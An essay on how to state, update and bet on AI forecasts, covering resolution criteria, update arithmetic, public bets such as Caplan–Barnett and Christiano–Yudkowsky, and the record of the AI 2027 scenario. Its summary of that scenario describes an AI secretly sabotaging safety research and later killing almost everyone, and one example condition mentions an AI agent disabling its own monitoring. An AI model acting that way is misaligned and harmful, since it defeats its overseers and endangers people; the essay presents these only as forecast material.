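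The standard score also ranged from 17.5% on the "low" reasoning setting to 62.7% on the maximum, while every score with the adapter was above 96%. A forecaster should therefore name the harness and either name the reasoning setting or accept the best score on any of them. The forecaster should also say whether contest entries count, since the winner of a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, for programs that can run offline, scored 72.56%.

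The choice of harness depends on the forecast. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the adapter to find out how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Forecasts about which company will lead should therefore use the standard harness. Someone warning about what AI can do should probably choose the adapter, because serious users, including those who misuse AI, will turn on whatever features help.

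A careful forecaster could have anticipated the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported how much an earlier model, GPT-5.6, gained from retaining its reasoning and condensing conversations. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, clearly labeled, but old forecasts that named only the benchmark are still ambiguous.

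The dispute over Amodei's forecast was partly about facts that only Anthropic could check. With ARC-AGI-3, everyone agrees on the facts, and the only problem is the wording. Before publishing, a forecaster can look for such problems by inventing a few borderline outcomes, such as a passing score on an unusual setup or a result that arrives a day late, and asking a friend and a critic separately how they would judge each one. If they disagree about an outcome, the forecast needs another sentence to make clear how it would be judged.

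### How much a result should change a belief

Good resolution criteria establish whether an event happened. The forecaster also needs an update condition, so that listeners know what the forecaster will think afterwards.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI able to replace human AI researchers will arrive early, meaning by some chosen date. She picks a sign that she thinks has a 90% chance of appearing within a year if such AI will arrive early, and a 30% chance if it won't. Imagining 100 possible futures makes the implications easier to see.

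| | Sign appears | Sign doesn't appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| No early arrival | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

If the sign appears, she must be in one of the 54 futures in the first column. AI arrives early in 36 of them, so her belief should rise to 36 ÷ 54 = 67%. If it doesn't appear, AI arrives early in only 4 of the remaining 46 futures, so her belief should fall to 9%.

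Before the year begins, these two possible beliefs have to average back to the one she holds now:

0.54 × 67% + 0.46 × 9% ≈ 40%

If the average came to 50%, she would already expect to become more confident, so she would have no reason to wait for the sign before raising her estimate. For the same reason, if seeing the sign would make her more confident, not seeing it must make her less confident. An advocate who will become more worried if an AI system misbehaves in a test, but no less worried if it behaves well, isn't treating the test as evidence.

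The two changes can differ in size. Suppose a more dramatic sign has a 20% chance of appearing if early arrival is true and a 5% chance if it isn't. Seeing it would raise her belief from 40% to 73%, but not seeing it would lower her belief only to 36%, because she never thought the sign was likely. So people who warn about AI can honestly say that a disaster next year would change their minds a lot and a quiet year only a little. They can't say that a quiet year would change nothing, unless they think a disaster next year is equally likely whether or not they are right.

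Readers can use the same rule to work out the missing half of a one-sided condition. The researcher imagined earlier would lower a 30% chance of catastrophe to 20% if AI tools weren't making AI research at least 1.5 times as fast by the end of 2027. If the researcher gives that speed-up a 60% chance, then seeing it happen must raise the estimate to about 37%. A researcher who doesn't accept that rise must have got one of the other numbers wrong.

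Forecasters usually most need to defend their estimate of how likely the sign would be if they were wrong. They should publish this estimate with the others, because it's easy to focus on what one's own view predicts and neglect what a rival view predicts. If a critic shows that the first sign would appear 60% rather than 30% of the time without early arrival, seeing it should raise the forecaster's belief in early arrival only from 40% to 50%.

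### Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5

Greenblatt came close to publishing a full update condition in the summer of 2025. In the weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5, he forecast in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?* (2025) that the model would have a 50% time horizon of 2.75 hours. OpenAI's previous major model, o3, had come out about four months earlier with a horizon of 1.5 hours. Horizons had recently been doubling every four months, so the trend implied three hours, and he expected GPT-5 to fall slightly short of that.

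He also said that a horizon above six hours would show that progress in 2025 was relatively fast, and that he would expect it to continue. If GPT-5 fell below the trend, that would be a strong case against his idea that companies could soon make AI much better at programming by training it more heavily on programming tasks. He planned to reassess two to six weeks after the release, once people had time to learn what the model could do.

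This was more than most forecasters provide, but Greenblatt didn't say how far below the trend a result would have to fall to change his beliefs, or by how much they would change. He acknowledged that even two-hour and three-hour horizons were hard to tell apart. The official result was 2 hours 17 minutes. A commenter pointed out that excluding spurious failures raised it to 2 hours 41 minutes, almost exactly what Greenblatt had forecast. Both figures were below the trend, but only the first was clearly so.

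In August, in the Redwood Research post mentioned earlier, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. For the start of 2033, he lowered it only from 50% to 45%. In odds, the first change implies that he thought the year's evidence was nearly twice as likely if full automation wouldn't arrive by 2029 than if it would. The second implies that he thought the evidence was only about 1.2 times as likely if it wouldn't arrive by 2033, because one disappointing year has less bearing on a later date.

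He made these cuts even though AI had been improving faster than usual. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer term. But at the start of the year he had thought even faster progress was plausible, with horizons perhaps reaching eight hours by August. So AI progress had sped up and a leading forecaster now expected powerful AI later, though many readers would have thought that one of those claims must be wrong. An update condition makes such a revision easier to follow, because readers can compare the result with what the forecaster expected instead of with the previous year.

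Greenblatt also explained which steps had become harder to believe. He thought full automation by 2029 would probably require AI to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. For that to happen, the length of tasks AI could complete would have to double every 96 days, but he expected it to double about every 170 days. He put the chance of reaching that milestone in time at roughly 25%, and thought automating research engineering would probably take more than another year after that. His explanation gave readers new signs to watch, and when AI beat his expectations in 2026, he raised his estimate again.

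One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. He replied at Redwood Research that most of the revision came from the rest of the year's evidence, and that the release had only prompted him to write it up. That is reasonable, but it makes his July post harder to use as a test of whether he keeps his word, because he revised his beliefs mainly on evidence other than the one observation he had named in advance.

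### Valentine's proposal for 2028

In the mid-2025 post *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) suggested that everyone in the online community around the forum LessWrong who feared AI catastrophe should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation "feels basically like it does today". The post compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls too far. Valentine, a long-standing member of the community, suspected that some of the alarm came from people's own emotional distress, which would make AI doom seem imminent however many years passed. Valentine also thought that two decades of trying to frighten people into action had achieved little and worn many of them out.

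Committing to a date in advance makes sense if you suspect that people will always find a reason to carry on. But commenters pointed out serious problems with the condition. One objected that most of the people concerned didn't expect anything terrible by 2028. Those with fairly short timelines mostly thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so nothing terrible happening by 2028 would be consistent with about 80% of their recorded forecasts.

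The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose someone is 50% sure that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe. They think the chance that nothing dramatic will happen before 2028 is 85% if they are right and 100% if they are wrong. If nothing dramatic happens by then, their belief should fall to about 46%, which is a real change but too small to justify abandoning a career.

Another commenter replied that the public had mostly heard the shortest timelines, because *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* attracted far more attention than longer forecasts. On this view, people who were worried because of those two works should reconsider if 2028 looks normal, even if specialists shouldn't. This seems right, and it means a single condition can't suit a whole community, because each person's condition has to start from what that person expected.

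Slow AI progress would also be better evidence about timing than about danger. One commenter wrote that if little had changed by 2028, superintelligence would probably be further away, but people would know no more about how dangerous it would be. The clearest evidence against the worry would be a superintelligent AI that did no harm, and waiting for that is like "pulling the trigger to see if the gun is loaded". The same commenter named two reassuring signs that could appear earlier: AI progress that needed even more computing power than current trends suggest, and slower improvement in algorithms despite wide use of capable coding tools. Either could become an update condition if given a number and a date.

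The most basic fault was that "basically like today" had no clear meaning, which Valentine admitted in the post, asking for suggestions. If it refers to what AI can do, the condition has probably failed already, since the longest 50% time horizon was about 1.5 hours around the time of the post and is now at least 16 hours. But Valentine wrote in the comments that the situation would probably look more and more dire, and that the real question was whether it had become worse or people's distress only made it seem so. Alarm would rise under either explanation, so rising alarm can't show which is right. Valentine repeatedly asked what people should expect to see in 2028 if distress was the cause, but never got a usable answer.

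### Promises to act

Valentine was asking people to act in 2028 as well as to change their beliefs. This resembles an if-then commitment, a promise to take a particular action if a particular thing happens. The best-known examples in AI are companies' safety policies, such as Anthropic's, which Amodei described at the Council on Foreign Relations event. The company sorts its models by level of danger and has to introduce stricter security and safeguards as they reach each level. A model reaches level three if, for example, it could let an unskilled person do biological weapons work that would otherwise require a PhD in virology.

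People can agree on if-then commitments without agreeing about probabilities, which is an important advantage over update conditions. Someone who gives such a model a 5% chance of appearing next year and someone who gives it 50% can both support a rule about what to do if it appears. Outsiders can also check whether a company introduced a safeguard, but not whether a forecaster's belief really fell from 40% to 9%.

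The averaging rule doesn't apply to actions. A company can promise stricter security if its model proves dangerous without promising laxer security if the model proves safe, because the right action depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as on the probabilities. An if-then commitment still doesn't justify a one-sided update condition. "If AI misbehaves, we must act" is a good policy, but it doesn't specify what the advocate will believe if AI behaves well.

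These commitments need the same careful wording as forecasts. *When AI builds itself* says a pause in AI development would have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but the systems for verifying this don't exist yet, so the commitment may never require it to do anything. Greenblatt also lists as a misconception the belief that Anthropic will follow its safety policy and therefore won't impose large risks.

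An individual advocate can make a smaller promise that is easier to check. For example, someone who briefs legislators might write: "If no independent evaluator has reported an AI agent disabling its own monitoring by June 30, 2028, I will halve my stated probability of losing control of AI by 2035, and send the new figure to everyone I have briefed." Sending out the new figure would be somewhat embarrassing, so committing to it makes the promise to halve the estimate more believable.

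### Testing whether a condition was real

Forecasters learn how firmly they hold to a condition for changing their minds only when a forecast fails. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on world politics over many years, and in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he described seven defences they used when their forecasts failed. He had asked some of the experts beforehand how likely an event was if their own view was right and if a rival view was right, the two probabilities needed for an update condition. After a miss, many changed their minds much less than they should have, given those probabilities.

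The table adapts the seven defences to AI and suggests what a forecaster could write in advance to deal with each.

| Defence | How it might sound | What to write beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I assumed companies wouldn't slow down." | The assumption, and a rule that the forecast is void without it |
| An outside shock intervened | "Nobody could have foreseen the chip shortage." | A short list of shocks that void the forecast; all others count |
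| It almost happened | "The model scored 84%, and I said 85%." | An exact threshold, with no rounding |
| Only the timing was off | "It will happen next year." | What the new estimate will be if the date passes |
| The subject is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast AI." | A probability that already allows for this |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to warn too early than too late." | The forecast, kept separate from the advice |
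| Something unlikely happened | "I only said 80%." | A full list of forecasts, so that others can check whether 80% was right |

Some of these defences will be true. Companies may slow down, and forecasts made with 80% confidence should miss one time in five. The test is whether the forecaster mentioned the defence before the result. Valentine foresaw one that would especially tempt people who warn about AI. If the scenario in *AI 2027* didn't come true, they could claim that its publicity had changed the outcome, and therefore that the same strategy was finally working. A forecaster who expects a warning to change events should say in advance who will act differently because of it, and how.

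Greenblatt did fairly well on this test. After GPT-5 he could have blamed spurious failures or METR's ageing tasks, which he had already warned might become unreliable for long horizons, but he lowered his estimates instead. Amodei did worse, because he defended his code forecast with a distinction between teams and companies that he hadn't made in March. He also told Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is small for a forecast about 2035 but several times the length of a six-month forecast.

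"Only the timing was off" is the hardest defence to judge, because it's often partly true. One commenter on Greenblatt's July post pointed out that someone in 2020 might have expected companies to turn language models into popular chatbots quickly. By mid-2022 they hadn't, and some well-informed people wondered whether the technology had stalled. ChatGPT came out that November, so anyone who had completely given up on the idea that summer would have been wrong.

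A forecaster can deal with this by working out in advance what a delay would imply. The imaginary forecaster in the first section gave an AI milestone a 37% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 58% chance by the end of 2030. If 2028 ends without it, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 should fall to

(58 − 37) ÷ (100 − 37) ≈ 33%

and the median should move from 2030 to about 2032. An audience will see the date slip by two years and may suspect that it will always slip. But the original numbers already required this change, just as they allowed a 37% chance that the milestone would arrive first and there would be no slip at all. If the forecaster publishes the later date now, as what they will say in January 2029 if nothing has happened, listeners can check whether they keep to it. A forecaster who still says 2030 at that point will need to show new evidence of faster progress.

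## Making public bets

A public bet gives at least one other person a reason to check a forecast that might otherwise be forgotten, even if it was published with a probability and an update condition. The opponent has agreed to the wording, gains if the forecaster is wrong, and will ask for the money on a known date. An ordinary forecast can also have good resolution criteria, but its author usually writes them alone.

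Public bets about AI are mostly small. Many of the best-known are for a few hundred dollars, and one involved no money. The odds matter more than the sum, because both sides have to agree on them and readers can use them to work out how confident each side ought to be.

### Reading a probability from the stakes

The break-even probability is the chance of winning at which a bettor neither gains nor loses money on average:

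break-even probability = amount risked ÷ (amount risked + possible winnings)

Anyone who bets for the money should think their own chance of winning is higher than that.

| Bettor | Claim | Risks | To win | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | AI will draw complicated scenes correctly by June 2025 | $100 | $100 | 50% |
| Matthew Barnett | AI will get As on a professor's exams by January 2029 | $500 | $500 | 50% |
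| Miles Brundage | AI will be able to do eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% |
| The authors of AI 2027 | Their scenario will prove as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 post | $100 | $800 | 11% |
| Remmelt Ellen | The AI market will crash by the end of 2026 | $5,000 | $25,000 | 17% |

The two sides' break-even probabilities always add up to 100%. Brundage needs to be at least 91% sure of winning, so his opponent, Gary Marcus, needs to be only 9% sure. The odds therefore suggest that Brundage was very confident, but Marcus could have been anywhere from 10% to 99% sure. Marcus and Brundage warn readers in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024) not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

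Ellen has already lost the bet. Under the terms in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a crash required two of the following: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion, and Ellen's opponent reported asking for payment in the comments on the bet. At these odds, the bet was worth taking for anyone who gave a crash a 20% chance, so the loss alone doesn't show that it was a mistake.

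Two people who disagree about how likely an event is can both expect to profit from a bet priced between their probabilities. Say one gives the event 16% and the other gives it 8%. The first could risk $10 to win $90 from the second, a bet that breaks even at 10%. By their own estimates, the first would gain $6 on average and the second $2.

### Olympiad gold, with no money at stake

Those two probabilities come from a real bet. In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, were arguing about whether AI would transform the world gradually or in a sudden leap. They struggled to find a testable disagreement but eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual six-problem contest for school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in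 any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

They staked "epistemic credit", measured in the bits described earlier. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If it didn't, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

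Christiano also wrote down how losing would change his other beliefs. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. (The averaging rule from the last section implies that a win should have lowered the 25% only to about 24%.) He then listed questions on which the result would have little bearing, such as whether AI progress is smooth in fields that attract a lot of investment, since few people had invested in proving theorems.

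In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. The two men had at times used different deadlines. Christiano explained on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* that he had meant an AI built before the contest, not by the end of the year, but he confirmed that he had lost.

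The 2025 IMO was a noisy test. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that five of the problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Christiano had anticipated this in 2022, noting that an AI could win gold through a lucky set of easy problems and would have four chances to do so. He separately gave a less than 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky never gave a number for that, so Christiano could earn no credit from it. Any credit would have lasted only a year anyway, since several AI systems got perfect scores at the July 2026 contest, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

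One commenter thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's was far too large an update, given how little time either had spent studying the IMO, and suggested about 5%. Christiano largely agreed. When the bet was settled, another reader had lost track of what the original disagreement was. Still, Christiano handled the bet well: he said beforehand how much the result would matter, and he conceded when he lost.

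### Announcing a win too early

In June 2022, AI image generators could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, they tended to put it on the astronaut. Scott Alexander wrote that he expected such problems to disappear after a few months of research. A commenter called Vitor thought solving them would take real understanding of the world, and the two bet $100 on it.

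Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms of a bet on AI image generation. On June 1, 2025, the bettors would give the best available model five prompts and have it make ten images for each. One prompt asked for a stained-glass scene in a library, with a raven holding a key perched on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win if one of the ten images was right in every detail for at least three of the prompts. The writer Gwern Branwen would judge any dispute.

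Three months later, Alexander published *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). He thought Google's Imagen model had got three prompts right, but his readers disagreed so loudly that Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, asked his staff to grade the pictures. They accepted only one. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim. In January 2024, Chen's team found that a newer model had managed two prompts, although prediction-market users had given a 62% chance that Alexander would have won by then. On the agreed date, ChatGPT got all five right, and Gwern confirmed the win.

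Alexander gained nothing by announcing early that he had won. The terms set a single test date, so he couldn't have won before then, however good the pictures were. He went on to win comfortably, but for almost three years critics could cite his failed boast. An advocate who wants the option of an early win should write it into the terms and let the judge announce the result.

He won the bet even though his original forecast was wrong. He had expected the problems to go away within months, but by his own later grading, no model met the standard until about December 2024. Vitor had given him a generous deadline of three years.

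The win didn't persuade other sceptics. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the bet's specific terms but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build and understand wholes in terms of their parts. Alexander reported that ChatGPT still failed a harder prompt with a fox, a newspaper, a basketball and a raven. Marcus hadn't agreed to the five prompts, so he could say they proved little. To change a particular critic's mind, an advocate has to bet against that critic or at least get them to approve the terms.

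### Caplan's exams

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on one of his labour economics midterms, and was unimpressed by claims that AI would soon do much better. He reckoned that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what is promised. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI and later a co-founder of Mechanize, bet against him in January 2023.

*AI Bet!* sets out the terms of a bet between Caplan and Barnett. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, and grade the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five, and otherwise loses $500. Since Caplan is both a bettor and the examiner, Barnett can appeal to another economist, who can throw out an unfair exam. If more than four are thrown out, the bet is cancelled. In case of death or incapacity, Caplan's heirs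 keep the money.

About three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100, the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan reported the result with "no small dismay" in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He first suspected that his own blog post was in the model's training data. But GPT-4 also scored 74 out of 90 on an exam from later that year, well above the 50 he required for an A, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. The bet requires five As, and in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 was good enough to win. The full test isn't due until 2029, but AI has improved so much since GPT-4 that Caplan is very likely to lose.

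A reader had objected to Caplan's 95% when he announced the bet. Someone who always predicts failure will be right about most technologies, but will miss every important one until it's too obvious to ignore. Caplan's wager exposed this weakness within months. He might not have made such a specific prediction in an ordinary essay about hype.

Barnett has also bet against AI enthusiasts. In 2022, he and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that at most one of a list of AI milestones would occur before 2026. Users of the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?* at one point gave them only an 8% chance of winning. Together, the two bets show that Barnett expected more from AI than Caplan did but still underestimated its progress.

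### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a much more ambitious bet in December 2024. To win, he has to show that AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Ordinary adults can do some of them, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Others include writing legal briefs with no invented cases and writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. The hardest are producing Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays or Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help.

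Brundage can't win unless AI manages at least one of those last three tasks, since only seven others remain. If it manages only one, it must also succeed at all seven others. An early group of 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. If they were right, his expected loss was about $16,000.

Each man has pledged to donate his full stake to charity whether he wins or loses. In effect, the winner chooses where all $22,000 goes. If Brundage loses, he will have no say over the money, but he will be no poorer than if he had won.

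In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote on September 3 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That count now looks too low. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. Days after Marcus wrote, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and used Astra to formalise the proof. These results bear on two more of the tasks, the discovery task and the task of converting written proofs into a form that computers can check. A panel of judges with wide discretion will decide the bet, so none of this settles it. The judges may also count a task that nobody has attempted if they conclude that AI could have done it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

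The bet's ten tasks have also been useful for checking other people's claims. Either side would find the list hard to dismiss as rigged, because a sceptic and an optimist both signed it. When Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, declared in September that artificial general intelligence had arrived, he didn't define it. Marcus responded by pointing to the ten tasks, and AGI Society included them in its own comparison.

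### The bets offered by the authors of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) asked people who disagreed with the scenario to do so publicly, so that everyone could later see who was right, and offered to bet. According to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit bet that the scenario would be less accurate than *What 2026 looks like*. If it proves as accurate by April 2028, Kulveit pays the group $800, and if not, the group pays him $100. The judges will come from a list of three people and the three best AI models at the time.

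The group needs only an 11% chance of winning to break even, yet the post's own writer, a member of the team, thought the bet was a bad deal and candidly called it giving money away. Treating a group's bet as the shared opinion of its members would therefore be misleading. Kulveit could also win even if AI 2027 is a good forecast, because the older post set a high standard.

A larger problem was that most of the bets people offered the authors depended on whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would happen in 2027 or 2028. Ten such bets would test little more than one would, so the authors asked instead for bets on what will happen if there is an intelligence explosion. These conditional bets could test their understanding of the process as well as their dates, but would all be void if the explosion didn't happen.

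### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets on human extinction and wins can't collect the money, so the opponent usually pays first. In 2017, Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030.

This sounds like an even-odds bet that reveals a belief in doom of at least 50%. But Yudkowsky also has the use of the money for about 13 years. Suppose he can earn 2% a year above inflation. His $100 would grow to

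100 × 1.02¹³ ≈ $129

He breaks even if the $200 he may have to repay, multiplied by the chance that he has to repay it, equals $129:

(1 − chance of doom) × 200 = 129, so chance of doom ≈ 35%

The answer depends heavily on the return.

| Yearly return above inflation | Break-even chance of doom |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 6% |

So a reader who doesn't know what else Yudkowsky could have done with the money can't infer much about his beliefs from the bet. The calculation also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him either way, but money is no use to someone who dies before spending it.

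The option of an ordinary loan makes the bet even harder to interpret. Doubling money in 13 years takes about 5.5% a year, so Yudkowsky is in effect borrowing at 5.5% above inflation. He wouldn't have to repay a bank after the end of the world either, so if he could borrow from one at 3%, the bank loan would be the better deal however likely he thought doom was.

The main reason to accept worse terms is publicity. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027* describes a similar €10,000 wager by another opponent of the doom view. Colbourn said in the comments that the major motive was signalling, and another commenter pointed out that a bank loan would have done much less for his advocacy. That's a good motive, but it means the odds partly reflect how much the publicity was worth to him.

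Bets on doom are a poor way to build a track record. Nobody will be left to notice if the advocate wins, so the only visible outcome is a loss. Someone who gives doom a 40% chance would have a 60% chance of visibly losing and no chance of visibly winning. Betting on something that should happen well before the catastrophe would be better.

### Five metals, 1980 to 1990

The most famous bet by people warning of disaster was about the prices of raw materials. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, had predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The economist Julian Simon thought that a growing population would find ways to make resources more plentiful. In 1980 he challenged his opponents to choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away, and offered to bet that the prices wouldn't rise by then.

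Ehrlich accepted, together with the scientists John Harte and John Holdren. On paper, they bought $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, for a total of $1,000. If the inflation-adjusted price of the same quantities had gone up by September 1990, Simon would pay them the increase, and if it had gone down, they would pay him the decrease. They could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

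The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. The $1,000 basket was worth about $424 in 1980 dollars, so Ehrlich's side sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon was partly lucky. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of shortages, then a recession reduced demand, and in 1985 the international cartel propping up tin prices collapsed. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or Skill?*, repeated the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won in more than half of them.

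The prices of five metals were also a poor measure of what Ehrlich feared. Famine and damage to the natural world could get worse while metal prices fell. But he had agreed to the measure, and his critics could explain the bet in 30 seconds, much more easily than the dispute behind it. After *The New York Times Magazine* told the story in December 1990, opponents of environmental regulation used it for decades, including in arguments about climate change, where metal prices are almost irrelevant. When Barack Obama chose Holdren as his science adviser in 2008, critics brought up the bet again. The bet doesn't account for all of Ehrlich's lost credibility, because his famine forecast had failed too.

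He tried to get a rematch on better terms. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon bets on 15 trends, at $1,000 each, including global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Temperature and carbon dioxide did rise over the proposed period, but few people remember the offer because Simon never accepted it.

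Ehrlich's mistake was to let one bet on one decade stand for his whole argument. Someone who warns about AI could repeat it by betting on, say, unemployment in 2027, which could stay low while AI systems became much harder to control. It would be safer to make several smaller bets whose outcomes depend on different causes and that end on different dates, and to publish a note with each, like Christiano's, on what a loss would and wouldn't imply.

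### Small stakes, rich bettors and people who decline

Critics often complain that a $100 bet proves nothing about what the bettor believes, and arithmetic gives them some support. Suppose an advocate bets $100 at even odds and values the publicity at $50, win or lose. The break-even probability falls from 50% to 25%, because a win is now worth $150 and a loss costs only $50. With a $10,000 stake and the same $50 of publicity, it stays almost at 50%. Larger stakes therefore give readers better information, but only if they are large for the bettor, since a millionaire may care more about an hour of attention than about $10,000.

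Small bets can still be useful. Alexander risked little money, but he had to admit to his readers that he'd claimed victory too soon. For most advocates, the embarrassment of losing is probably a larger penalty than the money, and wealth doesn't easily offset it.

Some of the people whose forecasts matter most won't bet. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) publicly offered Musk a $500,000 bet on the future of AI. After Musk predicted AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, Marcus offered to bet against that too, and *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025* describes how another investor raised the sum. Neither offer led to a bet. Musk can't have been worried about the cost, since half a million dollars is trivial to him.

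People refuse bets for many reasons other than doubt. They may dislike the terms, distrust the other person to pay, have no money to spare, or not want to give a critic publicity. Open offers are risky for the person making them because the people keenest to accept will often know something the offerer doesn't. For example, an employee may have seen an unreleased model. Anyone making an open offer should limit the total amount at stake, set a closing date, and exclude people with inside information.

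If nobody will bet, a prize may work better. AI 2027 promised thousands of dollars for the best alternative scenarios, which gives critics a reason to write down what they expect without risking anything of their own.

Even a bet with a willing opponent and a clear winner can fail to change anyone's opinion. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, Michael Vassar, who took the losing side, asked beforehand how winning such bets could get people to change their views. The most practical answer is probably for each side to publish, along with the terms, what outcome would change their views.

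## Keeping score in public: how AI 2027 fared

Unlike a bet, which is settled once, a long scenario makes dozens of claims that can be checked at different times, so somebody has to keep grading them. AI 2027 is the best-documented example in AI. Since April 2025, its authors have graded it, corrected it, and moved their dates later and then earlier again, while critics and journalists have made their own assessments.

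### What the scenario predicted

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked out the story, and Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from over 100 people. The AI Futures Project said its goal was "predictive accuracy".

In the story, the AI agents of 2025 are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, and by early 2026 its software is improving 1.5 times as fast as it would with human researchers alone. In early 2027 AI almost fully automates coding, and China steals OpenBrain's model. AI then improves itself so quickly that by December it far surpasses the best humans at every mental task. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, someone leaks this to *The New York Times*, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In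 one ending the race continues, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and narrowly avoids disaster.

The authors considered 2027 one of the most likely years for this takeoff, but by publication none of them had it as their median. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2027 when they started writing, but he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's was 2031. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that they kept the dates because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. They also kept the title, since colleagues had persuaded Kokotajlo that it should be short and include the year. He has since said that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better.

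The team's uncertainty about the year was public from the start, though easy to miss. Alexander's launch post at Astral Codex Ten had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". On November 22, 2025, the team added a note to the scenario's opening page explaining that 2027 was their mode and that their medians were later. Almost a million people had already visited the site in the first few weeks. Lifland told AXRP that the name made readers focus on the exact year more than the team had anticipated, and that some were annoyed to learn it wasn't the median.

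### A critic reads the code

The scenario came with a statistical model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal went through the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and found serious problems.

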